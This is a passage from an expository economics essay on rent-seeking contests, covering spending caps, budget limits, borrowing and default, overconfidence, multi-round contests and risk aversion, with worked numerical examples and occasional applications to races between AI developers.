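Convex costs can reverse the result. In one of Olszewski and Siegel's examples, there are half as many prizes as contestants, and the contestants' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They first suppose that the cost of a bid equals the bid. Without a cap, the top half of contestants bid 0.5 and the rest bid nothing, so the average bid is 0.25. A cap of 0.25 draws in contestants with lower valuations, so two-thirds of all contestants bid, but the average bid falls to 0.167.

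They then make each unit above 0.25 cost four times as much. Without a cap, the top half of contestants now bid only 0.3125 each, and the average bid is 0.156. A cap of 0.25 again leads two-thirds of contestants to bid 0.25, which raises the average to 0.167. The cap replaces a little high-cost effort at the top with more low-cost effort from the middle, and it leaves no contestant worse off.

In this example, bids rise but the average cost of making them falls from 0.25 to 0.167. Olszewski and Siegel prove that in a large contest a binding cap always lowers total costs, whatever the shape of the cost function. The reversal is therefore limited to effort or output, so a cap could lead a large field of contestants to produce more research, for example, but at a lower total cost. They also find that in large contests a cap that contestants can exceed at a cost always lowers bids, even if costs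 differ between contestants, so the exception in Che and Gale's reply does not arise there.

### When only one contestant is short of money

A legal cap applies to every contestant, but a shortage of funds may affect only some. Pastine and Pastine (2022), in *Equilibrium existence and expected payoffs in all-pay auctions with constraints*, give examples of both kinds of limit. American sports leagues limit what every team may pay its players. The two sides in a lawsuit share a deadline for collecting evidence but may have different amounts of money.

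*Simultaneous All-Pay Auctions with Budget Constraints* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2025) solves the contest between two rivals with unequal budgets. Its examples of contestants include companies developing large language models. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both rivals, and one is rich while the other has only 10. If both spend 10, the rich one wins, since it could always have spent a penny more.

In equilibrium, the rich contestant spends 10 nine times out of ten, and otherwise picks a sum between 0 and 10 at random. The poor one spends nothing nine times out of ten, and otherwise picks at random from the same range. If the poor contestant spends 6, it wins 6% of the time and breaks even on average. If the rich contestant spends 6, it wins 96% of the time and makes 90 on average, the same as if it spent 10. Neither can make more on average by changing how it spends. The rich contestant spends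 9.5 on average and the poor one 0.5, for an average total of 10.

The two kinds of contest respond very differently to a limit on one side:

| Who has a limit of 10 | Total in a lottery contest | Average total in an all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither contestant | 50 | 100 |
| Both | 20 | 20 |
| Only one | 31.6 | 10 |

In the all-pay auction, limiting one rival lowers total spending more than limiting both, while the opposite is true in the lottery contest. When both rivals in the auction have the same limit, each can force a tie by spending all of it, so both do. When only one is limited, the other can outspend it, and the limited rival mostly gives up. By this reasoning, if an AI race were as decisive as an all-pay auction, restricting one country's chips with export controls could lower total spending more than holding both countries to the same limit.

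A shortage of money can also leave the contestant who values the prize most with little chance of winning. Suppose the poor contestant values the prize at 100 and the rich one at 50. The poor one still wins only 1% of the time. If a cap of 10 applied to both, the poor one would win half the time.

Pastine and Pastine give a general rule for the profits in such contests. A contestant's reach is the most it is able and willing to spend. When there is one prize and no two contestants have exactly the same reach, the contestant with the highest reach makes an average profit equal to its valuation minus the second-highest reach, and the others make nothing on average. An earlier draft, *All-Pay Contests with Constraints* (2011), adds that only the budget of the contestant with the second-highest reach affects anyone's profit. If all the contestants value the prize equally, average total spending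 equals the second-highest reach. With a prize of 100 and budgets of 1,000, 40, 30 and 5, it is 40. Giving the richest contestant more money makes no difference, and neither does giving the third one up to 10 more. If the highest spender were as sure to win a race between AI developers, total spending would depend almost entirely on the second-best-funded developer's budget.

The condition that no two reaches are equal matters a great deal. Two rivals with 10 each spend 20 between them, but if one of them has a penny more, the average total drops to 10. Reaches can differ even under a legal cap, where exact equality sounds natural. As Pastine and Pastine point out, the law limits what people do, not how much influence it buys, so two lobbyists who give the same sum may not be equally persuasive.

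Suppose the politician prefers one lobbyist just enough to break ties in its favour. In the example with valuations of 8 and 2, a cap of 0.8 produces total spending of 1.6 if a coin toss settles ties. The average total falls to 0.68 if the politician favours the stronger lobbyist and to 0.92 if the politician favours the weaker one. Both are below the average of 1.25 without a cap. Pastine and Pastine, in *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying*, find that when the politician favours one side, tightening a binding cap always lowers expected contributions, and the cap always helps the favoured lobbyist.

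The increase that Che and Gale found in 1998 therefore requires a completely rigid cap and rivals who are otherwise almost perfectly matched in influence. This is possible in theory but seems unlikely to be common. However, according to *Caps on political contributions, monetary penalties and politician preferences* (2009), tighter caps can also increase total contributions if the politician favours one side and the penalty for exceeding the cap is a fine.

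### Decisiveness and new rivals

In their 1997 paper on rent seekers with limited budgets, Che and Gale suggested that the decisiveness of a contest, r, could reflect a country's political culture or be chosen by a politician. When budgets are limited, a less decisive contest can lead to more spending, so a society that tolerates the sale of political favours will not necessarily see more spending on them.

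The example of a rich contestant and a rival with 10 illustrates this. For a prize of 100, total spending at different levels of decisiveness is:

| Decisiveness, r | Total without limits | Total when one of two contestants has only 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 1 (lottery contest) | 50 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 100 | 34.5 |
| No upper bound (all-pay auction) | 100 | 10 |

In the lottery contest, the rich contestant spends 21.6, well above its rival's 10, because spending more still improves its chances. In the all-pay auction, anything it spends beyond 10 would be wasted.

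As the contest becomes more decisive, total spending rises before it falls. It peaks at about 34.7, when r is about 1.7, and slips to 33.5 at r = 2.5. At r = 2, the rich contestant spends 24.5, more than in the lottery contest, and the poor one still wins often enough, one time in seven, to make spending its 10 worthwhile. When r exceeds about 2.6, the poor contestant would lose money if it always spent its 10 and the rich one made its best response. In the all-pay auction, the poor contestant spends nothing nine times out of ten.

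If the poorer contestant's budget is less than half the value of the prize, total spending is higher in the lottery contest than in the all-pay auction. If the budget is more than half, spending is higher in the auction, because the lottery total can't exceed 50 with two contestants, while the auction total keeps rising with the poorer contestant's budget until it reaches 100.

Che and Gale also find that dissipation can remain partial when new rivals are free to enter. In the all-pay auction, the rich contestant can make a profit of almost 90 by spending slightly over 10, however many rivals with 10 each there are. Nobody else has to accept an average loss, so average profits must add up to at least 90, which leaves at most 10 for total spending. In a lottery contest, the same newcomers would raise total spending from 63.2 with four poor rivals to 90 with nine, because all ten contestants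 then want to spend only 9 each.

By contrast, total spending rises if a second rich contestant joins the rich one and its single poor rival. It goes from 31.6 to 58.5 in the lottery contest, and the average total goes from 10 to 100 in the all-pay auction.

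## Borrowed money and outside investors

A contestant that runs out of its own money can often borrow or find an investor. Its budget limit is then only the point at which money becomes more expensive.

Suppose each of n contestants has own funds w, and each dollar it borrows beyond them costs ρ more than a dollar of its own. (This extra cost covers the whole contest, so it isn't a yearly interest rate.) A contestant that spends x and borrows x − w has an average payoff of

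(x / X) × V − x − ρ(x − w).

The last dollar now costs 1 + ρ, so each contestant stops where (n − 1)V/(n²x) = 1 + ρ, which gives

x = (n − 1)V / (n²(1 + ρ)).

Contestants borrow only if w is below this amount. Otherwise they spend all the money they have, up to (n − 1)V/n², which is what they would spend if borrowed money cost no more than their own.

Take a prize of 100, five contestants with 8 each, and an extra cost of 0.25 per borrowed dollar. Each contestant spends 12.8. It borrows 4.8 of this and pays 1.2 in interest. Effort totals 64 and interest totals 6, so the contest costs them 70 in all, compared with 80 if borrowing cost nothing extra. Other levels of own funds give:

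| Own funds of each | Each spends | Total effort | Total interest | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.8 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| 8 | 12.8 | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| 12.8 | 12.8 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| 14 | 14 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 16 or more | 16 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

As long as contestants borrow, their own funds don't affect how much they spend, because only the cost of the last dollar matters. A hard limit is the extreme case where borrowing is so expensive that nobody does it. Contestants with own funds of 8 stop borrowing once ρ reaches 1, when a borrowed dollar costs twice as much as one of their own.

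Contestants with no funds of their own put in a fifth less effort than they would if they could borrow without interest, but their total cost is still 80. When the interest rate ρ rises, effort falls by the same factor as the cost per unit rises, so the total cost stays at (n − 1)V/n for any ρ. Each borrower with funds w of their own saves ρw in interest, so the total falls to 70 when each has 8.

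### What the interest pays for

Che and Gale warned that when bidders must borrow, their total expenditure may understate how much of the prize they dissipate. In the example where the contestants have no funds of their own, they spend a total of 64 on lawyers or research, but competing costs them 80.

Whether society also loses 80 depends on what the interest pays for. Some of it may cover real work, such as checking and monitoring borrowers and taking defaulters to court. The rest is a transfer. A lender with little competition may charge more than lending costs, in which case the contestants' loss is the lender's gain. Interest that makes up for expected defaults is also a transfer, because borrowers who repay cover the losses on those who don't. The cost to society is therefore between 64 and 80, and it will be nearer 80 if lenders spend heavily competing with one another for such profitable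 business.

Expensive credit doesn't hurt contestants who borrow everything, since each still makes an average profit of 4. The loss falls on whoever benefits from their effort. Something similar happens in takeover auctions, where bidders need outside money only if they win. *Financing Bidders in Bankruptcy and Takeover Auctions* (Vladimirov, 2011) found that they pass any increase in financing costs on to the seller in full by bidding less.

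### When losers default

So far every borrower has repaid its loan. Now suppose contestants have no money of their own, losers default, and lenders charge nothing extra for that risk, perhaps because they overlook it or expect a government to cover their losses. Only the winner repays, so a contestant's average payoff is

(x / X) × (V − x).

Spending an extra dollar raises the chance of winning V − x, but it also lowers the sum won by a dollar. With n identical contestants, these effects balance when (n − 1)(V − x) = nx, or

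x = (n − 1)V / (2n − 1).

With five contestants and a prize of 100, each contestant spends 44.4, for a total of 222. The total is 66.7 with two contestants and 120 with three, and it grows without limit as more join. Spending can exceed the prize here because the lenders bear the losses. They lend 222 and get back 44.4, while each contestant makes an average profit of 11.1, nearly three times what it would make with its own money.

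The same formula describes contests in which only the winner has to pay her bid, which Yates (2011) studied in *Winner-pay contests*. *Risk and Risk Aversion Effects in Contests with Contingent Payments* (Liu, Rettenmaier and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of construction firms that compete for a local government project by promising extra amenities. Five such firms would each promise 44.4, but only the winner has to deliver, so D is 0.44. When losers default on loans, all five have already spent the money, so D is 2.22.

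Default also changes the effect of risk aversion. Contestants who lose nothing by losing can spend more to make winning more likely, though they gain less if they win, and cautious people like that trade. Liu and Rettenmaier's group proved that risk aversion always raises spending in contests of this kind. If the five contestants have square-root utility and no other wealth, each spends 61.5, compared with 44.4 if they are risk-neutral. Skaperdas and Gan (1995), in *Risk Aversion in Contests*, found that under limited liability the more risk-averse contestant always has the better chance of winning.

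### Lenders who know the odds

The excess disappears if lenders price default correctly and can hold borrowers to the agreed spending. A lender who finances spending of x for a contestant with a chance p of winning must be repaid x/p after a win to break even. The contestant's average payoff is then p(V − x/p) = pV − x, the same as if it were spending its own money. Each of the five contestants borrows 16 and promises to repay 80 if it wins, a high repayment that only compensates the lender for the four-in-five chance of default.

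Having the winner repay everyone's spending also works, even if nobody controls how much each contestant spends. Liu and Rettenmaier's group describe an agency with a fixed budget for developing and making a product. The agency gives several firms seed money for prototypes, then gives the winner whatever remains for production, so the winner in effect pays for all the prototypes. With five firms, each would again spend 16.

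If lenders can't control spending, pricing loans correctly may push it below the usual level. Suppose lenders charge 5 dollars per dollar lent, due only from the winner, and let contestants choose how much to borrow. With five contestants, lenders break even at this rate. Each contestant borrows and spends 8.9, for a total of 44.4. The winner owes 44.4 out of the prize, so an extra chance of winning is worth less than it would be without the debt.

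*Cash Breeds Success*, by Schroth and Szalay, applies similar logic to patent races. Investors can't verify a firm's effort, and they take a share of its profits if it wins. The more outside money the firm needs, the larger that share has to be and the less effort it makes. Firms with more cash of their own are therefore more likely to win. The costly-borrowing model gives a rough size for this advantage. If one of five contestants has ample funds and the others borrow everything at an extra cost of 0.25, the rich one spends 22.2 and the others 11.1 each, so it wins a third of the time instead of a fifth.

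Schroth and Szalay tested their prediction on American drug patents awarded between 1975 and 1999. A firm was more likely to win a patent if it had more cash, and less likely if its rivals did. They estimate that doubling a firm's cash raised its research spending by at most 43% in 1990–94, but by about 100% in 1995–99. They had to use firms' earlier patents to infer which firms were racing for each new one, and they covered only listed companies. Still, this is fairly direct evidence that outside money was an imperfect substitute for a firm's own, even in an industry of large companies.

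### Debt taken on before the contest

*Oligopoly and Financial Structure* (Brander and Lewis, 1986) showed that debt can make firms more aggressive even when lenders foresee the risk of default and charge for it. In the model, two competing firms first choose how much debt to issue and then how much to produce, before they know how strong demand will be. If a firm goes bankrupt, its shareholders get nothing and lenders take what is left, so the size of the shortfall doesn't matter to shareholders. Managers who serve them therefore choose output by considering only the outcomes in which the firm avoids bankruptcy. Brander and Lewis compare this to a football team that is losing late in the game and takes risks it would normally avoid.

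The same can happen in a contest. Suppose five firms each have 50 in cash, and one of them issues bonds that promise 50 and gives the proceeds to its shareholders. If it loses the contest, all its remaining cash goes to the bondholders, so spending that cash costs the shareholders nothing unless the firm wins. The firm spends 36.5. Its rivals see its debt and each cut their spending from 16 to 12.3. The indebted firm wins 43% of the time, and its average profit from the contest, shared between shareholders and bondholders, is 6.1 instead of the 4 it would earn without the debt. Lenders pay 29 for the bonds, the average amount the bonds repay.

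If all five firms do this, each spends 44.4 and the total is again 222. Lenders who foresee this pay only 14.4 for bonds that promise 50, so shareholders bear the loss when the bonds are sold. But the fair price doesn't reduce spending, because each firm chooses its spending after it has sold the bonds. Brander and Lewis assume that bond contracts don't restrict what managers do later. A contract that capped contest spending at 16 would remove the excess.

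Researchers disagree about how common this effect is. Brander and Lewis note that it reverses if extra output or effort pays off most in bad times, as advertising might when demand is weak. *Bankruptcy Costs and the Theory of Oligopoly* (Brander and Lewis, 1988) adds the costs of bankruptcy. If these are fixed, more debt still raises output, but if they are proportional, output first falls and then rises as debt increases. *Product Market Competition and Optimal Debt Contracts* assumes that lenders know less than borrowers and design the best contract they can. It finds that the cost of finance outweighs the limited-liability effect, so indebted firms compete less aggressively.

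Fulghieri and Nagarajan (1992), in *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments*, ask whether rivals should believe a firm will stay aggressive when it can renegotiate its debt. They find that renegotiation may undo the commitment if borrower and lender have the same information, but generally not if one knows more than the other.

Povel and Raith (2004) list three models in which debt makes firms more aggressive, two in which it makes them less so, and one in which either can happen. Schroth and Szalay cite one study that found more debt softened competition between supermarkets and another that found it reduced firms' research spending. So debt can make firms more aggressive, but it seems unwise to expect this of every firm that borrows.

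### Overconfidence

Contestants may also spend too much because they overrate themselves. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, suppose that each contestant believes its own spending is λ times as effective as it really is. If its rivals spend T, it thinks its chance of winning is λx/(λx + T). When all n contestants make this mistake, each spends

λ(n − 1)V / (λ + n − 1)².

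For a prize of 100, total spending is:

| Overconfidence, λ | Two contestants | Five contestants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 50 | 80 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 111 |
| 4 | 32 | 125 |
| 16 | 11.1 | 80 |

With n contestants, more overconfidence raises spending if λ is below n − 1 and lowers it if λ is above n − 1. With two contestants, it always lowers spending. At λ = n − 1, each contestant thinks it has an even chance of winning. A contestant who expects to be behind overestimates how much each extra dollar will help, so it spends more, while one who already expects to win comfortably sees little point in spending more.

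In a large field, slight overconfidence is enough to make total spending equal the value of the prize (full dissipation). With five contestants, this takes a λ of about 1.53, at which each thinks it has a 28% chance of winning when its actual chance is 20%. Overconfidence also attracts more entrants, and it can drive out contestants who judge their chances correctly. For example, five overconfident contestants with a λ of 2 together spend more than the prize is worth, so a realistic newcomer would stay out.

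These results depend on the kind of mistake contestants make. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris mention earlier work in which an overconfident contestant underestimates its costs instead, which raises its effort even against a single rival. In another of their own cases, weaker contestants wrongly think they are as able as the strong ones but always spend less than them.

Well-informed lenders can restrain overconfident borrowers. At a λ of 1.53, each of the five contestants wants to spend 20. A lender who knows that the true odds are one in five needs 100 back from the winner, which is the whole prize, so even an optimist would gain nothing from the loan. If lenders are repaid only out of the prize and judge the odds correctly, they can't afford to lend more than the prize, V, in total. Any spending above V must come from the contestants' own money or from lenders who are overconfident too.

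### Investors with stakes in several rivals

An investor can avoid much of the risk of a contest by backing several contestants. Liu and Rettenmaier's group give the example of a golfer whose sponsor pays all the costs of competing in return for a share of any winnings. A sponsor who backs one golfer may lose everything, but one who backs the whole field is sure to back the winner. To break even, sponsors need their share of the winnings to cover the players' costs on average, so total spending can't exceed the prize.

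Diversified investors should therefore be willing to provide money more cheaply, which raises spending. But an investor who owns parts of several rivals also loses when one takes the prize from another. Brander and Lewis left common shareholders out of their model, but it is easy to add them to the lottery contest. Suppose managers count each dollar of a rival's profit as κ dollars of their own firm's profit. Winning then gains them V for their own firm but costs them κV, because a rival would otherwise have won. Each firm competes as if the prize were worth only (1 − κ)V, and spends

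(1 − κ)(n − 1)V / n².

With five firms and κ = 0.5, total spending falls from 80 to 40. At κ = 1, the firms have no reason to compete, since the owners get the prize whichever firm wins.

Which effect is larger depends on how much control the investors have. If diversified investors lower the extra cost of outside money from 0.25 to zero, firms with no funds of their own raise their total effort from 64 to 80. A κ of 0.2 would bring it back to 64. Investors who have no say over how firms spend the money lower the cost of finance without restraining effort. If several AI developers share investors, the effect on spending would therefore depend on whether those investors can influence it.

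### Money with no other use

Some contestants must spend their budget on the contest or lose it, such as a department that has to return unspent money at the end of the year. Spending then costs the contestant nothing, so its average payoff is its share of total spending times the value of the prize, (x/X) × V. This always rises with its own spending, x, so it spends everything. Five contestants with 40 each spend 200 in total, whether the prize is worth 100 or 10.

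In most cases leftover money is probably worth something, but less than its full value. If a contestant values an unspent dollar at δ, it spends the smaller of its budget and (n − 1)V/(n²δ). With five contestants, a prize of 100 and budgets of 40, each spends 16 at δ = 1, 32 at δ = 0.5, and its whole budget at δ = 0.4 or below. Once contestants spend everything they have, the budget determines their spending as well as limiting it. Contestants may be happy with this, but whoever gave them the money could have used it elsewhere.

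Konrad and Morath, in *Collective Action and Intragroup Conflict with Fixed Budgets*, apply this idea to groups. Each member has a use-it-or-lose-it budget, whose size only that member knows, and can spend it on helping the group win a prize or on fighting other members for that prize. Groups often compete effectively even though members could leave the group's effort to others and save their money for the internal fight. Either several members contribute or one volunteer pays for the whole effort.

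### Contests over several rounds

A race may consist of many smaller contests, and the order of wins and losses can then affect spending even if nobody has a budget limit. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, study two equal rivals who fight a series of battles for one final prize. They prove that

D < 1 − φ^L,

where L is the smallest number of battles in which someone can win the prize, and φ is the fraction of the prize that each rival would keep as average profit in a single battle. In a lottery contest φ is a quarter, so in a best-of-three series total spending must be below 94% of the prize.

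The actual figure is lower. Suppose the prize is 100 and each battle is a lottery contest. If the score reaches one win each, both rivals spend 25 on the last battle and expect a profit of 25. Winning the second battle is therefore worth 75 to the leader, who would get 100 by winning and still expect 25 after losing. It is worth only 25 to the trailing rival. The leader spends 14.1 and the trailing rival 4.7, so the leader wins the series there three times out of four. Total spending averages 64, well above the 50 spent in a single battle but far below the 100 that full dissipation would require.

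This discouragement persists in longer contests. Deng and colleagues find that the rivals' combined spending stays below a fixed fraction of the prize in a best-of series of any length. The same is true of a tug-of-war, which a contestant wins by getting a certain number of victories ahead. Rivals spend nearly the whole prize only when leads keep being reversed, for example when a contestant must win many battles in a row and a single defeat wipes out its lead.

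Budget limits also link rounds, because money spent in one round isn't available in the next. *Sequential Contests with Synergy and Budget Constraints* (Megidish and Sela, 2011) considers two rivals, each with a single budget for two consecutive contests that have separate prizes. If budgets are tight enough, both rivals split their money equally between the rounds, even if a second win is worth much more or less than a first. Suppose a first win is worth 100 and a second 60. Winning the first round brings 100 but makes the next prize worth 40 less to the winner, which lowers the value of that first win by 20 on average, to 80. In the second round, the prize is worth 60 to the rival who won the first and 100 to the other, which also averages 80.

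In their review of earlier work, Megidish and Sela report that other models predict heavier spending in early rounds. This can happen when later rounds have fewer contestants. Suppose groups of five compete for places in a two-person final, and unspent money has no other use. Each contestant then spends 8 dollars in the first round for every 5 it keeps for the final, because each extra ticket it buys lowers the value of its other tickets less in a larger group. Megidish and Sela also cite a finding that weak contestants spend more at the start, while strong ones save for later.

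The result of one round can also determine the budget for the next. In the earlier example, two equal rivals start with 30 each and compete twice for a prize of 100. If they look ahead, each has a reason to spend more in the first round, to leave a defeated rival short of money in the second, but also a reason to save in case it loses. These incentives almost cancel out, and each spends 23.2 in the first round, compared with 25 without budget limits. In the second round, the loser spends its remaining 6.8 and the winner spends 19.3, for a total of about 26 instead of 50.

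This fits Grossmann's finding that most of the effect comes in the second round. He also found, to his surprise, that larger prizes in both rounds reduce total spending in the second. With prizes of 120, each rival spends 25.3 in the first round, which leaves the loser only 4.7 for the second, and total second-round spending falls to 23.8. A greater difference in how much the rivals value the prizes makes both of them spend more in the first round.

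These effects are much weaker if the loser can borrow. A loser with 6.8 left and access to loans at an extra cost of 0.25 would spend 19.8 in the second round, and the winner would spend 24.7. Total spending would be 44 instead of 26, and the first-round winner's chance of winning again would fall from 74% to 56%. Early defeats therefore reduce later spending mainly when they also cut off the loser's access to outside money. For an AI developer that falls behind, investors' view of its prospects may matter more than its remaining cash.

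## Risk aversion when there are few contestants

A budget limit stops contestants from spending as much as they want, while risk aversion changes how much they want to spend. Risk aversion can push that amount up or down because spending is partly a bet, which leaves contestants poorer if they lose, and partly insurance, which makes losing less likely.

Two rivals start with $100 each and spend $25 each to compete for a prize of $100. The winner ends up with $175 and the loser with $75. If one of them spends $26 instead, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%, and it ends up with $174 or $74. Its average wealth barely changes, so a contestant who cares only about averages is indifferent. A risk-averse contestant has to weigh the slightly better chance of winning against being a dollar poorer whether it wins or loses.

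### The formula for two contestants

Suppose a contestant with wealth w spends x, and total spending is X. Its expected utility is

(x/X) × u(w − x + V) + (1 − x/X) × u(w − x).

An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by T/X², where T is what its rivals spend. It also costs a dollar whether the contestant wins or loses. Write u′ for marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from one more dollar at a given level of wealth. The contestant stops spending when

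(T/X²) × [u(w − x + V) − u(w − x)] = (x/X) × u′(w − x + V) + (1 − x/X) × u′(w − x).

If n identical contestants each spend x, then x/X is 1/n and T/X² is (n − 1)/(n²x). The difference in utility between winning and losing equals V times A, where A is the average marginal utility across all levels of wealth between the two outcomes. So

x = [(n − 1)V/n²] × A / [(1/n) × u′(w − x + V) + (1 − 1/n) × u′(w − x)].

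The part before A is what contestants spend when they are indifferent to risk. With two contestants it is V/4, and the formula becomes

x = (V/4) × A / M,

where M is the mean of marginal utility at the two end points, winning and losing.

Whether A is larger or smaller than M depends on how marginal utility falls as wealth rises. If it falls in a straight line, as it does when utility is quadratic, its average over the range, A, equals the mean of its end values, M, and contestants spend exactly V/4, however risk-averse they are. If marginal utility falls steeply at first and then levels off, contestants are called prudent. The curve then lies below the straight line between its ends, so A is less than M and they spend less than V/4. If marginal utility falls slowly at first and then faster, contestants are imprudent and spend more than V/4.

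For each case, the table lists how much contestants spend competing for a prize of 100 and the smallest sure sum they would accept instead of a coin toss that pays 100 or nothing. The lower that sum, the more they dislike the gamble.

| Preferences of both contestants | Sure sum they would accept | Each spends |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk | 50 | 25 |
| Square-root utility, wealth of 100 | 46 | 23.9 |
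| Constant absolute risk aversion, α = 0.01 | 38 | 23.1 |
| Quadratic utility (u′ = 1 − c/200 at wealth c), wealth of 50 | 38 | 25 |
| Imprudent (u′ = 1 − (c/150)²), wealth of 50 | 32 | 27.8 |
| Constant absolute risk aversion, α = 0.02 | 28 | 19.0 |
| Constant absolute risk aversion, α = 0.04 | 17 | 12.1 |

The imprudent contestants dislike the coin toss more than those with α = 0.01 do, yet they spend more (27.8 compared with 23.1). So knowing that two contestants are risk-averse isn't enough to predict whether they will spend more or less than V/4.

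Sahm (2017), in *Risk aversion and prudence in contests*, explains the quadratic case in terms of variance. A contestant with quadratic utility cares only about the mean and variance of their wealth. The variance is p(1 − p)V², where p is the chance of winning and V is the prize. It is highest when p is one half, so a small change in p from there barely affects it. Spending an extra dollar therefore adds almost no risk, and the contestant weighs that dollar as a risk-neutral contestant would. In Sahm's example, a contestant with quadratic utility faces a risk-neutral rival, and both spend V/4.

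A prudent contestant has another reason to spend less. It would rather face any given gamble when it is richer, and lower spending leaves it richer whether it wins or loses.

### From Hillman and Katz to Treich

Economists studied risk aversion in contests because it affected their estimates of the cost of monopoly. They could rarely observe what firms spent to get a monopoly, so they estimated it from the monopoly's profits. *Risk-Averse Rent Seekers and The Social Cost of Monopoly Power* (Hillman and Katz, 1984, reprinted 2008) found that spending by risk-averse firms would fall short of the prize, but it dealt mainly with contests among many firms, where the effect of risk aversion is clearer.

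In 1991, Millner and Pratt found that in a contest between two people, risk-averse contestants spend less than risk-neutral ones if and only if they are also prudent. In 1995, Skaperdas and Gan described two opposing effects of risk aversion. It gives contestants a reason to spend less, which keeps more of their money safe (the gambling effect), and a reason to spend more, which makes losing less likely (the self-protection effect).

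In 1997, Konrad and Schlesinger, in *Risk Aversion in Rent-Seeking and Rent-Augmenting Games*, showed that the overall effect can go either way for any finite number of contestants. They separated the effect of extra spending on risk into a spread and a contraction. Suppose an extra dollar leaves average wealth unchanged, because the better chance of winning is worth exactly a dollar:

- The dollar makes losers poorer, and part of the added chance of winning makes up for this on average. That spreads the outcomes out, since the worst one gets worse and the best one gets more likely.
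- The dollar also makes winners poorer, and the rest of the added chance makes up for that. This pulls the outcomes together, since the best one gets slightly worse and the worst one gets less likely.

The spread is proportional to the chance of losing and the contraction to the chance of winning. Two equal rivals are each as likely to win as to lose, so the two effects are the same size. But the spread affects people when they are poor, and the contraction when they are rich. Prudent people mind risk more when they are poor, so the spread matters more to them and they spend less.

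With more than two contestants, each is more likely to lose than to win, so the spread is larger than the contraction, which discourages spending even without prudence. When there are two contestants, the imprudent ones in the table spend 27.8, compared with 25 for risk-neutral contestants. With three, they spend 20.9 instead of 22.2. With ten, if they all spend the same, they spend 6.2 instead of 9.

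Treich showed in 2010 that if identical risk-averse contestants are also prudent, they spend less than risk-neutral ones, however many contestants there are. Sahm extended this by comparing two pairs of risk-averse rivals. The more risk-averse pair spends less if it is also more averse to downside risk, meaning risk at low levels of wealth.

Given these results, risk aversion probably reduces spending in practice, even between two rivals. The utility functions that economists use most, with constant absolute or constant relative risk aversion, both imply prudence. Sahm also cites experiments in which more risk-averse people tend to be more prudent. The effect may be small, though. In the square-root example, risk aversion reduces total spending by only 4%.

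### When one contestant is the favourite

*Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests* (Cornes and Hartley, 2008) found that prudent, risk-averse contestants in an unequal contest make less total effort than risk-neutral ones, provided that no contestant has more than a 50% chance of winning. This condition always holds if every contestant is identical to at least one other.

Extra spending can reduce risk for a favourite. A contestant with a 90% chance of winning can spend more to make its small chance of losing even smaller. With α = 0.01 and a prize of 100, risk aversion makes a contestant want to spend more, rather than less, when its chance of winning is above 58%, if its rival's spending stays the same. At α = 0.02 the threshold is 66%.

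Suppose each of the favourite's dollars counts as much as nine of its rival's. If both are risk-neutral, each spends 9 and the favourite wins 90% of the time. If only the favourite is risk-averse, with α = 0.01, it spends 9.7, its discouraged rival spends only 6.3, and the favourite wins 93% of the time. The money spent falls from 18 to 16, but total effort rises from 90 to 93 if each of the favourite's dollars is counted nine times.

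Differences in risk aversion also affect who wins. Under constant absolute risk aversion, the less risk-averse of two otherwise equal rivals spends more and wins more often. March and Sahm, in *Contests as Selection Mechanisms*, find that whether a bold contestant can beat a more able but more cautious one depends on the size of the prize. Suppose the able contestant has α = 0.02 and its dollars count double, while its rival is risk-neutral. The able one wins about two-thirds of the time when the prize is 100, 48% of the time at 200 and only 25% at 400. When the prize is small, risk hardly matters and ability decides the contest. As the prize grows, the bold contestant raises its spending by more than the cautious one does.

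### More than one equilibrium

Risk aversion can also make a contest less predictable. Under risk neutrality, the lottery contest has a single equilibrium. Cornes and Hartley give an example with several, in which ten identical contestants compete for a prize of 1. Each has the utility function

u(c) = c − 0.45c²,

where c is the change in its wealth. In one equilibrium all ten spend 0.0563, compared with 0.09 if they were risk-neutral. In another, any three of them spend 0.184 each and the other seven spend nothing.

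The seven stay out because of what the three spend. If rivals spend T in total, a first small amount of money buys a chance of winning equal to that amount divided by T. It is worth spending only if T is less than

[u(V) − u(0)] / u′(0),

which is the contestant's drop-out value. In this example it is 0.55. The three active contestants spend 0.551 between them, just enough to keep everyone else out. When all ten are active, each faces rivals who spend only 0.506 in total, so it is worth competing.

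Active contestants are willing to spend so much because they win more often. A contestant who expects to win expects to be rich, so money matters less to them. The effect is very strong in this example, where getting the whole prize without spending anything would cut the value of an extra dollar by 90%. Identical people can therefore have good reason either to spend heavily or to stay out, depending on what the others do.

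In the example, individual spending is much harder to predict than total spending. The same calculation gives equilibria with any number of active contestants from three to ten, and total spending is always between 0.551 and 0.566. But a given contestant might spend nothing or as much as 0.184. If only three of ten similar firms competed for a prize, that wouldn't show that the other seven were poorer or more cautious. When only three compete, competing is worth as much to each of them as a sure gain of 4% of the prize, compared with about 0.2% when all ten compete.

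However, most contests seem unlikely to have more than one equilibrium. Cornes and Hartley prove that there is only one if an extra dollar is always worth at least half as much to a contestant after winning as after losing. With logarithmic utility, this holds whenever contestants start with at least twice the value of the prize. Sahm also cites a 2009 proof by Yamazaki that the equilibrium is unique if absolute risk aversion does not increase with wealth. It does increase in the ten-contestant example, where people would pay more to avoid the same gamble if they were richer. That attitude seems unusual, but prudence alone doesn't rule out multiple equilibria. Cornes and Hartley note that a slight change to the utility function makes all ten contestants prudent and still leaves more than one equilibrium.

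### Spending before the prize is awarded

The models so far assume that spending and the prize come at the same time, but contestants often have to pay for research and lobbying long before anyone wins. Menegatti (2020), in *Risk aversion in two-period rent-seeking games*, finds that in this case risk aversion reduces spending even without prudence, as long as contestants are no richer when they spend than when the prize is awarded, not counting the prize itself.

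Let w₀ be a contestant's wealth when it spends, and w₁ its wealth when somebody wins. Ignoring any preference for having money sooner, each of n identical contestants spends

x = [(n − 1)V/n²] × A₁ / u′(w₀ − x),

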